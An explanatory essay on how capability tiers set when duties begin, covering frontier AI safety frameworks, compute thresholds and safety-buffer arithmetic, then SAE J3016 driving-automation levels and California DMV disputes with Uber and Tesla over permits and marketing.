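# Capability tiers in driving automation and AI: how definitions decide when obligations begin

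## How a capability tier creates an obligation

A capability tier scheme sorts machines into tiers by what they can do. Some tiers carry duties, such as getting a permit, adding a safeguard, filing a report or pausing work. Regulators and engineers have written such schemes for automated driving since 2013, and AI companies and lawmakers have written them for general-purpose AI since 2023. The boundary between two tiers is a threshold, and the finding or event that starts a duty is a trigger.

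Suppose a developer trains two language models on the same data with the same methods, one with 9.9 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and one with 1.01 × 10^25. Few users could tell them apart, but the European Union's AI Act counts a model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. For the larger model, the developer must run evaluations, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The smaller model's compute total triggers none of these duties. Any scheme that imposes duties at a fixed threshold will treat some nearly identical systems differently, because ability increases gradually.

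### Six choices

A capability-tier scheme has to specify what to measure, where to set the threshold, who classifies a system, when they must do it, what follows from the result, and who may change the wording. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient example because it covers all six in one document.

Anthropic tested its models for dangerous skills. One threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, which Anthropic calls ASL-3. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. Full testing was due when a model's "effective compute" (a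 measure that converts performance gains into the extra computing power needed to achieve them by scale alone) had increased fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. The same officer also proposed changes in the wording to the company's board.

Changing any one of these choices can change when a duty begins, even if the others stay fixed. Wording is the most obvious example. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model, but two panels of biologists could agree on every test result and still disagree about what "significantly" means. Timing matters as much, because a threshold triggers no duty if nobody has to check it. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework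 lets the company's own advisory group decide when to run the deeper tests on a model that may be nearing the most dangerous tier.

When an obligation begins also depends on who classifies a system and what they must prove. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. A failure to demonstrate safety therefore triggered the obligation, which could happen long before anyone demonstrated danger. This default probably did more to bring the obligation forward than the exact position of the threshold. For a model just barely below the threshold, the officer could also limit further training until the stricter safeguards were in place.

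Whether a duty is binding or voluntary depends largely on who can change its wording. A law or contract binds a developer because the developer cannot amend it alone and someone else can enforce it. A company can amend its own policy alone, and no one else can enforce it. At least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures in them are voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" in its first sentence, and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

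California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. Such laws can mix the two kinds of duty. For example, California's statute requires a large developer to publish a framework, but the developer writes its capability thresholds.

### What a threshold refers to

A threshold has to be based on some fact about a system, and existing schemes use four kinds: the maker's intended use, a capability that testers have found, a proxy, and an effect in the world.

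A car's level of driving automation depends on intended use, as stated by the manufacturer. This is convenient because everyone knows the level before the first car is sold. The typical failure is a mismatch between the manufacturer's description and the car's actual use or capability. Drivers may use a feature in ways its maker disclaims, or the maker may understate what a system can do and so keep it in a lower tier. Intended use is an even weaker basis for classifying general-purpose AI. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins, whatever its developer intended.

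Testing for the capability itself measures the danger more directly, but the usual failure is a false negative, where testers get less out of the model than a determined attacker would. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, has no natural end point. Anthropic (2023) conceded in the first version of its policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and that training a model to refuse harmful requests may mask an ability it still has.

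Tests can also become too easy to measure the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. AISI's 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that one recent model completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and another did so on five of the six. AISI had capped the amount of text each model could process per task; without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate an estimate. Such a test suite can still show that a model has passed a threshold below the level of its hardest tasks, but not whether it has passed a higher one.

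Using training compute as a proxy avoids most of this trouble, because a developer can measure it and can forecast it before the training run begins. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as a measure that correlates with risk and that outsiders can verify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the standard objection in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold may miss a small model with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. A threshold also becomes outdated as better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. The two sources disagree less than the debate suggests, though. Heim and Koessler want compute to trigger further scrutiny, the Forum would accept it as an initial filter, and neither proposes using it to decide which safeguards a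 model needs.

The remaining option is to wait for an effect. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic treats one threshold for automated AI research as met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. An effect that has already happened is hard to dispute, but the obligation then begins late, and somebody still has to establish the cause, since more staff or computing power could also speed up progress. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", also covers a forecast doubling, which reduces the delay but again requires judgement.

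None of the four is a measure of risk. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a *risk threshold* is a limit on that combination, while a *capability threshold* is a limit on what a system can do before its developer must add safeguards. Older industries have risk thresholds in plain numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear rule that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable. The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on how many malicious people have access to the model and how well society has prepared. (Usage is loose: OpenAI's 2023 framework had "risk thresholds" that were, on these definitions, capability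 thresholds.)

In principle, a company or regulator should start by deciding how much risk is tolerable. It then models the paths from a capability to a harm and sets the threshold at the capability where the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example in which a model would belong in Anthropic's fourth safety level if its risk *before* safeguards exceeded one in 10,000 a year. Measuring risk before safeguards prevents a developer from using the safeguards a tier requires to argue that a model doesn't belong in that tier.

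Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well, because frontier AI lacks the decades of recorded failures that aviation has. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, which seems right for now. Severity is easier to specify. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Someone would still have to judge how likely the harm was.

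### Two errors, and who pays for them

A scheme can impose a duty too early, on a system that did not need it, or too late, on a system that has been dangerous for some time. Moving the threshold to make one error less likely makes the other more likely. In a public consultation run alongside the expert survey in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), one participant said that a compute threshold set too low subjects too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high becomes "a decorative measure".

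If a duty begins too early, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards or delay, but if it begins too late, most of the harm falls on outsiders. Let C be the cost of the duty, H the harm it would prevent if the system is dangerous, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Counting everyone's losses, the duty is worth imposing once p × H exceeds C, or once p exceeds C/H. If H is 20 times C, the duty should start at a probability of 5 per cent. But a developer that bears all of C and only a tenth of H would find the duty worthwhile only at 50 per cent. It can therefore delay the duty too long without misreporting any test result, simply by waiting for evidence that it considers sufficient.

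Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, second only to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Letting AI companies alone set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43. These are opinions about incentives and do not establish how any company has behaved. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than everyone else (an average of 0.5 against 1.33) of having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. This may be because they are closer to the companies that would have this duty, though they may also know more about false alarms.

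Fixing the line in advance helps because a company can no longer look at a finished model and decide that its risk was acceptable all along. But Koessler and colleagues note that a firm risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce a low risk estimate rather than move the threshold.

### How early the alarm must sound

Even an honest classifier will be late if the alarm sounds only at the dangerous level itself, because tests come at intervals and safeguards take time to build. Hence the safety buffer, the gap between the point at which a test raises the alarm and the point at which the capability becomes dangerous. Its size follows from three quantities. Write T for the months between tests, B for the months it takes to build safeguards, and d for the months in which capability doubles. In the worst case a model sits just under the alarm on the day of a test. It grows unnoticed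 for T months, the next test catches it, and it grows for another B months while engineers build the safeguards. So:

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((T + B)/d)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that capability doubles every 4 months, tests run every 6 months, and safeguards take another 6 months to prepare. Capability can then double three times in the 12 months before safeguards are ready, an eightfold increase, so the warning threshold must be one eighth of the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is 80 on some scale, the threshold is 10. A model that scores just under 10 in January reaches about 28 in July, when the next test catches it, and about 80 the following January, when the safeguards are ready.

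If capability instead doubles every 8 months, it doubles one and a half times in the same year, growing by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)). The alarm can then be set as high as 28, or 35 per cent of the dangerous level.

A wrong guess about the doubling time produces the two errors above. Suppose a developer assumes 8 months and sets the alarm at 28, but the true doubling time is 4 months. A model just under 28 in January reaches 80 by July, so it is already dangerous when the alarm first sounds, and it reaches about 226 by the time the safeguards are ready. If the developer instead sets the alarm at 10 and the true doubling time is 8 months, the safeguards are finished 12 to 18 months before they are needed, at an expense the developer will notice.

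The buffer can be made smaller in several ways. In the 4-month case, monthly tests would let the alarm rise from 12.5 to about 30 per cent of the dangerous level, and building safeguards ahead of time would let it rise to 35. The most drastic option is to pause until safeguards are ready. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, and aimed to place the alarm sixfold below the level of concern. Because six exceeds four, a model should not jump the whole buffer between two compute-triggered tests, and training could continue while the tests ran. The buffer made no allowance for the time it takes to build safeguards, but it did not have to, because Anthropic also promised to pause training if they were not ready, and during a pause B drops out of the formula. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*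 left less margin, with tests at every sixfold increase and an alarm meant to sound before a model came within sixfold of the critical level. If safeguards lagged, the company would put development or deployment on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise tests.

All of this depends on knowing d, and estimates of d change. AISI put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. In the 12-month example, that revision would lower the alarm from 35 per cent of the dangerous level to 17 per cent. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. If they were the start of a faster trend, 17 per cent would also be too high.

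## 2013 to 2021: defining the levels of driving automation

Three organisations published levels of driving automation within about a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, included its list in a preliminary policy statement in 2013. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published another in July 2013, in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the aerospace and vehicle industries, followed in January 2014 with document J3016.

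According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of J3016, SAE largely adopted BASt's five levels, renamed them, wrote supporting definitions and added a sixth, highest level for features that can drive anywhere. NHTSA's list also had five levels, numbered 0 to 4. The first edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), was an "Information Report". It defined in detail only the top three levels, at which the system does all of the driving, so at the threshold between Levels 2 and 3, only Level 3 had a detailed definition.

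Carmakers did much to decide which set of levels prevailed. In *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016) compared the three schemes for a consortium of Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen, in a project sponsored by NHTSA. They wanted levels that made clear who does what, gave each system exactly one classification, and let engineers identify the applicable requirements as soon as they proposed a design. The levels also had to be simple enough for drivers and independent of any particular technology. SAE's levels came closest to meeting these criteria, and the international, European and German carmakers' associations had already endorsed them. The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, then used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking judged that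 this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

### Five questions

J3016 depends on two definitions. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel. *Fallback* is the response when a system fails or the vehicle leaves the feature's operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the feature to work in). A person can respond by taking over the driving or by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop, which J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition". An automated system performing the fallback must bring the vehicle to such a stop.

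A flow chart by a Ford engineer, Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, reduces the classification to five yes-or-no questions.

The first question is whether the feature steers or controls speed on a sustained basis, in response to objects and events. If not, it is Level 0. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment, and so is ordinary cruise control, because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. A car with many safety features can therefore be Level 0. The second question is whether the feature controls steering and speed at the same time. If it controls only one, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a distance from the car in front, it is Level 1. If it controls both but a driver has to supervise it in normal operation, it is Level 2. A feature that needs no supervision but relies on a person to take over when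 something goes wrong is Level 3. One that manages its own fallback is Level 4 if its design domain has limits and Level 5 if it has none.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and reacts | Who handles fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
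| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A traffic-jam example in Tellis's slides shows how the system's responsibilities change between Levels 2 and 4. A car is moving along a straight road with the feature engaged when debris falls from a truck, a situation outside the feature's design domain. At Level 2 the system does not have to recognise the debris, because the driver is supposed to be watching. At Level 3 the system has to recognise that it is reaching its limits and alert a person who may have been looking elsewhere, early enough for that person to take over. At Level 4 it has to find a safe place to stop even if nobody responds.

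Under J3016, a person at Level 3 need not monitor the road but should be "receptive", like somebody who notices a fire alarm without listening for it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals for help. Tellis acknowledges in the slides that a way of bringing the person's attention back to the road "requires invention".

The threshold between Levels 3 and 4 is strict. A feature that can park itself on the shoulder when the shoulder is clear, but otherwise needs a person, stays at Level 3. The threshold for Level 5 is less strict. A Level 5 feature must handle any road and weather that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, so it may stop for a white-out snowstorm. Its maker may also limit it to one country for legal or business reasons.

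### What the revisions changed

These thresholds have moved very little since 2014. The 2016 edition of SAE International's *J3016* kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the first edition. It clarified the differences between the lower levels, defined all six levels in detail, and had the firmer status of a "Recommended Practice". Over the same years, SAE replaced the vague term "driving mode" with "operational design domain". The June 2018 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, added terms, corrected a few errors and explained often misunderstood points at greater length.

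SAE wrote the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent version. The main changes, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), were a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. Those terms affect classification. For example, a driverless car might stop in front of an object until a remote employee looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The employee has only given advice, so the feature can still be Level 4. If the feature relied on the employee to take over the driving when it failed, it would be Level 3. Since 2021, a vehicle built to run without a driver on board can also be Level 3, whereas earlier editions allowed only Levels 4 and 5.

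Work on the next edition of ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* began in August 2023, according to its project entry, but the two bodies have not published it.

### A level follows from the maker's intent

J3016 assigns levels to features rather than to whole cars, although people often speak of a "Level 2 car". One car can have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, perhaps all running on the same hardware. The level at any moment is that of the feature the driver has engaged.

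The manufacturer decides a feature's level. In a section of J3016 headed, in part, "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", SAE International explains that no complete set of tests could identify or verify the level. The level expresses design intent, meaning what the manufacturer built the feature to do and what role it expects the user to play. How the feature or the user actually behaves does not automatically change the level. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, J3016 still counts that person as the one ready to take over. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 just because it meets a road it cannot handle.

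Two cars with identical sensors, computers and software can illustrate the consequences. Both steer, brake and react to traffic on city streets while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and intervenes about once every 200 miles (an invented figure).

Company A sells its car to the public and tells owners that they must supervise it at all times. Company B's car is a prototype for a driverless taxi, and an employee in the seat supervises it until the company is ready to operate without her. Company A's feature is Level 2 because it requires supervision in normal operation. Company B classifies its feature by the taxi it intends to build, which will not require supervision. If the taxi will also handle its own fallback within one city, the prototype is already Level 4. J3016 explicitly states that it is incorrect to call such a feature Level 2 just because road testing requires a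 driver to supervise it.

An engineer with full access to both cars could not tell which was which. J3016 also sets no date by which Company B must remove the driver, and it does not move Company A's feature up a level if owners stop supervising it. This matters little in a glossary but a good deal once a law requires permits or crash reports for particular levels, which led to later complaints about a "Level 2 loophole".

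There is still a good reason to classify by intent. The level exists mainly so that the person in the seat knows what to do, and only the maker knows how far it has designed and tested the system to work without that person. If an outside tester watched Company A's car perform well for a month and relabelled it Level 4, owners might stop watching a system whose maker was counting on them to watch. Tellis and colleagues likewise proposed a form on which manufacturers would state each feature's level and intended use, and acknowledged that this depended on self-reporting.

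*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, treats a declared level, together with its design domain, as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. That seems the best way to understand it, but the promise is weaker at lower levels. A company that declares Level 4 promises that its system will handle its own failures, while one that declares Level 2 leaves most of the responsibility with the driver, however capable its system may be.

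### A description, with no safety grade

J3016 imposes no requirements, and its use is voluntary. An engineer may use it to conclude that a feature is not Level 4 because the feature sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback. But according to SAE, the engineer would be wrong to conclude that the feature is therefore "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

A system with a higher level number is not necessarily more advanced. Airport shuttles that run on a fixed course behind physical barriers have been Level 4 for decades. They need nobody to take over, but the barriers keep cyclists and other traffic out of their way. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. The level number combines the division of work between person and machine with the conditions in which it applies, although these are separate matters. SAE therefore wants people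 to state the design domain along with the level, as in "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres".

The level number also does not measure how well a feature works. It includes no crash rate, and a badly built Level 4 feature is still Level 4. Level 3 has a particular hazard because it relies on handing control to someone who has been allowed to look away, whereas a Level 2 driver should already be watching. Whether this makes Level 3 more dangerous in practice depends on the particular car and driver, and cannot be determined from the level alone.

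The levels rank driving systems by how little the maker expects from the human, so SAE goes a little too far in calling them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are names and not ranks. In the same document, SAE credits its version with a "step-wise progression through the levels". Each step up from Level 0 to Level 4 takes some work away from the person, and Level 5 removes the limits on where the system can do that work.

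### A vocabulary for engineers, and its other readers

SAE argues for standard terms because ordinary ones cause confusion. Some people use "autonomous" only for vehicles that can drive anywhere, others use it for any driving automation, and some US states define it in law as roughly Level 3 and above. "Self-driving" can mean that no driver is present, that no user is driving, or that the system does some of the driving. J3016 advises against both words. SAE argues that agreed levels let engineers write specifications, let lawmakers settle which vehicles a rule covers, and save everyone time. It thus expected lawmakers to use the levels to set the scope of rules, though it disclaimed any judgement about safety.

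The levels force a manufacturer to assign every part of the driving task to someone or something, and a parking example from Tellis and colleagues shows why this is useful. In some cars, the system steers into a parking space while the driver works the pedals and therefore judges whether it is safe to move. If engineers automate the pedals too, the car may control its motion more precisely than a person could, but its sensors may still miss an obstacle. Unless somebody has assigned the job of watching for obstacles, the driver may assume that the car is doing it while the engineers assume that the driver is.

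*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers understand which tasks each level leaves to them. The work came from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with co-authors from Consumer Reports, which publishes a magazine and tests products. Of the 292 people who took the online survey in July 2018, 111 saw SAE's names and definitions, and 181 saw one of three alternative sets written for consumers. For each of the six types of automation, respondents read the definition and ticked the tasks they would still have to perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They earned a point for each of the five boxes that they correctly ticked or left blank.

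Respondents scored an average of 2.77 out of 5, little better than the 2.5 expected from random guessing, even with the definitions in front of them. They did best at the two ends of the scale. The lowest scores among the alternative terms, between 1.35 and 1.62, were for a feature that does all the driving in limited conditions, such as on motorways. Scores that far below chance suggest a shared misreading more than random error, although respondents would also have lost points if they reasoned that the owner must still drive everywhere else.

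Plainer names did not solve the problem. The researchers compared SAE's version of each type with the best-scoring of the three alternatives, a method that favours the alternatives. Even so, the alternatives scored significantly higher for only two types and significantly lower for two, with no significant difference for the others. For example, "Assisted Driving" beat SAE's "Driver Assistance", but "Conditional Self-Driving" did worse than "High Driving Automation". Because the definitions differed as well as the names, the survey cannot show which made the difference. The sample was also far from typical, since respondents came through the websites of the AgeLab and a related research centre and were just over 62 on average. The survey is decent evidence that written definitions confuse people, but weaker evidence about how drivers behave in the car.

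Seppelt and colleagues also objected that SAE's scheme treats steering and watching the road as separate jobs, so that a system can take one and leave the other to the driver. They argued that people watch the road well partly because they are steering, and that a driver with nothing to do becomes less engaged and slower to respond. If so, Level 2 divides the work coherently but requires drivers to watch the road without steering, which people do poorly.

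They proposed that consumers should hear only two words, "driving" for technology that expects a driver in the driver's seat and "riding" for technology meant to work without one. SAE International kept the six levels, but its *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (2019) presented a simpler chart for consumers, with blue for features that need human supervision and green for those that do not. In SAE Update's *Navigating the language of vehicle autonomy* (2022), a spokesman for PAVE, a group that educates the public about automated vehicles, admitted that "we have not done enough to explain why this distinction matters".

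The two simplifications also put the main boundary in different places. The AgeLab's division counts a person using a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam as "driving", because the feature requires a driver in the seat, but SAE's chart puts that person on the unsupervised side. A Level 4 motorway feature is also hard to classify, since its user may sleep on the motorway but has to drive after the exit. *Driving Automation Definitions* handles both cases by instead sorting trips according to why a person might have to drive. The Level 3 user may have to take over to stay safe, while the Level 4 user has to drive only to reach the destination.

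## 2016 to 2026: permits and crash reports at the boundary of Level 2

California turned SAE's descriptive levels into a legal threshold. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle on public roads, but not a Level 2 vehicle. Because the level depends on what the maker intends the system to do, a company has a good deal of control over whether it needs a permit.

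### What a permit requires

California approved the current rules on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) called them the most comprehensive in the nation. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing, a company must first try its vehicles under controlled conditions, show that it can pay damages of $5 million, and describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The person in the driver's seat must be an employee, contractor or designee whom the company has certified as competent. The company may carry members of the public if it does not charge them. Testing with nobody in the driver's seat requires a separate permit.

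Selling the cars or running a commercial service takes a third permit. A companion *Order to Adopt* for deployment generally requires 50,000 miles of testing on public roads, covering all the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without. Permit holders then file quarterly reports, whose content depends on the level. For a Level 3 car, the maker reports each system failure that made the person in the seat take over. For Levels 4 and 5, it reports each time a driverless vehicle stopped in a traffic lane and could not continue by itself. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when one of its autonomous vehicles appears to break a traffic law.

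A carmaker with a Level 2 feature has none of these duties, although general vehicle-safety and advertising law still applies. Two companies have relied on that exemption in disputes with the DMV, with very different results.

### Uber's monitored cars

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel ready to take over. Twenty companies already had California testing permits, but Uber had not applied for one. Anthony Levandowski, who ran its self-driving programme, argued that the rules covered only cars that could drive without anyone controlling or monitoring them. Uber's cars needed someone to monitor them, so in his view they belonged with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

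Uber's argument had some basis in the text. California's statute defined autonomous technology by its capability to drive without a human's active physical control or monitoring. Draft rules in California DMV's *Express Terms Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), published less than three months earlier, used almost the same words and excluded driver-assistance systems that lacked this capability. Uber's position was plausible if "capability" meant what the car could safely do that day. Federal policy also gave Uber some support. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the Department of Transportation had made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their test vehicles, although NHTSA could tell them that it disagreed.

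The same day, the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, ordered Uber to stop and threatened to seek an injunction. The DMV's reading of the rules was better, because California then allowed testing only with a driver in the seat who could take over. If having a monitor exempted a car from the rules, no lawful test car would have needed a permit.

Uber kept driving for a week, until the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 of its cars on 21 December, saying Uber had not registered them as test vehicles. Uber then moved the fleet to Arizona, which required no testing permit. It obtained a California permit the following March, and no court ever ruled on its reading of the statute.

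In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, found that the person monitoring the car had been looking at her phone. A California permit might not have prevented the crash, since the state's testing rules also relied on a person to pay attention. But the crash showed that a monitor's presence alone can give little protection.

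The DMV has since ruled out Uber's argument in writing. An earlier *Order to Adopt* for testing defined autonomous mode as applying "with or without a natural person actively supervising" the technology. The 2026 rules add that a monitor's presence does not affect whether a vehicle counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

### Tesla's Level 2 label

In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of a feature from its Full Self-Driving package. The feature steered through city streets, stopped at traffic lights and made turns. The DMV asked Tesla how it classified the feature, and the legal website PlainSite later obtained the correspondence through public-records requests.

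Tesla's lawyers replied in November that the feature was Level 2, because the driver still had to watch the road. They listed things it might fail to recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December they added that Tesla expected the finished version to be Level 2 as well. The December statement mattered more, because under J3016 a test version of a planned driverless system would already have been Level 4 or 5.

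Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was publicly predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. The DMV raised this in a call with Tesla in March 2021. According to the DMV's memo of the call, Tesla's director of Autopilot software agreed that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". The memo also records Tesla as saying that the system could not move to a higher level until drivers needed to intervene only about once every one or two million miles. J3016 contains no such number. Tesla was describing the evidence it would want before changing its own intent, and it was free to choose any threshold.

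In January 2022 the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, wrote to a state senator that the department had concluded that Tesla's feature was Level 2 after watching several demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley. In the letter, as quoted in *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, he also warned that Tesla would need permits if the feature's capabilities came to meet the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle. He said the department was reconsidering the question, partly because of recent software updates and videos of dangerous use.

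A different answer would have required Tesla to obtain a deployment permit or withdraw the feature from the tens of thousands of ordinary customers using it by then, because the testing rules let only a company's own employees, contractors and designees drive its test vehicles. Such consequences give a regulator a strong reason not to reclassify a borderline system.

Mercedes-Benz did need a permit for a much more limited feature. In June 2023 the DMV allowed it to sell Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for certain motorways in daylight at up to 40 miles an hour. Tesla's feature handled far more kinds of road, but Mercedes had told its drivers that they could look away. The distinction makes some sense, because a driver who has looked away needs more protection from a faulty system. Still, Mercedes took on the permit duty along with more responsibility, while Tesla left responsibility with its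 customers and needed no permit.

### The ruling on Tesla's marketing

The DMV did act on the names Tesla gave its features. In 2016 it had drafted regulations that would have let companies advertise a car as self-driving or capable of "auto-pilot" only if it was Level 3, 4 or 5. Tesla responded, according to a report republished by Consumer Watchdog, that Autopilot did not make a car autonomous "any more than its namesake makes an aircraft autonomous".

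In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising. Tesla argued that the department had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge rejected that defence and found that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity. The judge also found that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention. The judge called that belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", as quoted in *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading*.

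The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the department adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalties (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot". Tesla did so in time to avoid a suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

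The marketing case depended on Tesla's Level 2 classification, because the names were misleading only if the cars needed constant supervision. The 2026 rules also treat marketing and classification separately. They treat a company as advertising an autonomous vehicle if it describes a vehicle in terms likely to make a reasonably prudent person think it is autonomous. Such advertising is unlawful unless the vehicle meets the definition and its maker has a permit. A misleading name can therefore lead to a penalty for advertising, but it does not turn a Level 2 car into one that needs a permit.

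### One company on both sides of the line

In January 2026 Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, that it lacked the permits needed for an autonomous ride service in the state. The company was carrying passengers under an ordinary charter permit, with a safety driver in the driver's seat and the Level 2 system engaged. This arrangement lets Tesla charge for rides, which a company testing an autonomous vehicle under a DMV permit may not do.

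Tesla started a ride service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some trips with no employee in the car. It reports crashes from this service to NHTSA as involving an automated driving system, a category that starts at Level 3. Tesla was therefore selling rides on both sides of the Level 3 threshold with closely related technology. In California, having a person in the driver's seat made a real difference to how the cars operated, but it also kept Tesla outside the permit rules.

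California's new definition gives the DMV more room to disagree with a manufacturer about whether a vehicle qualifies as autonomous. The old testing rules covered a vehicle with technology that made it "capable of operation" at Level 3, 4 or 5. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.7* (2025) replaced those words with a vehicle "capable" of operating at those levels or designed with that goal. The DMV may now use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department clarified this by adding examples: demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators, and media sources. A chief executive's public predictions could presumably count as relevant information.

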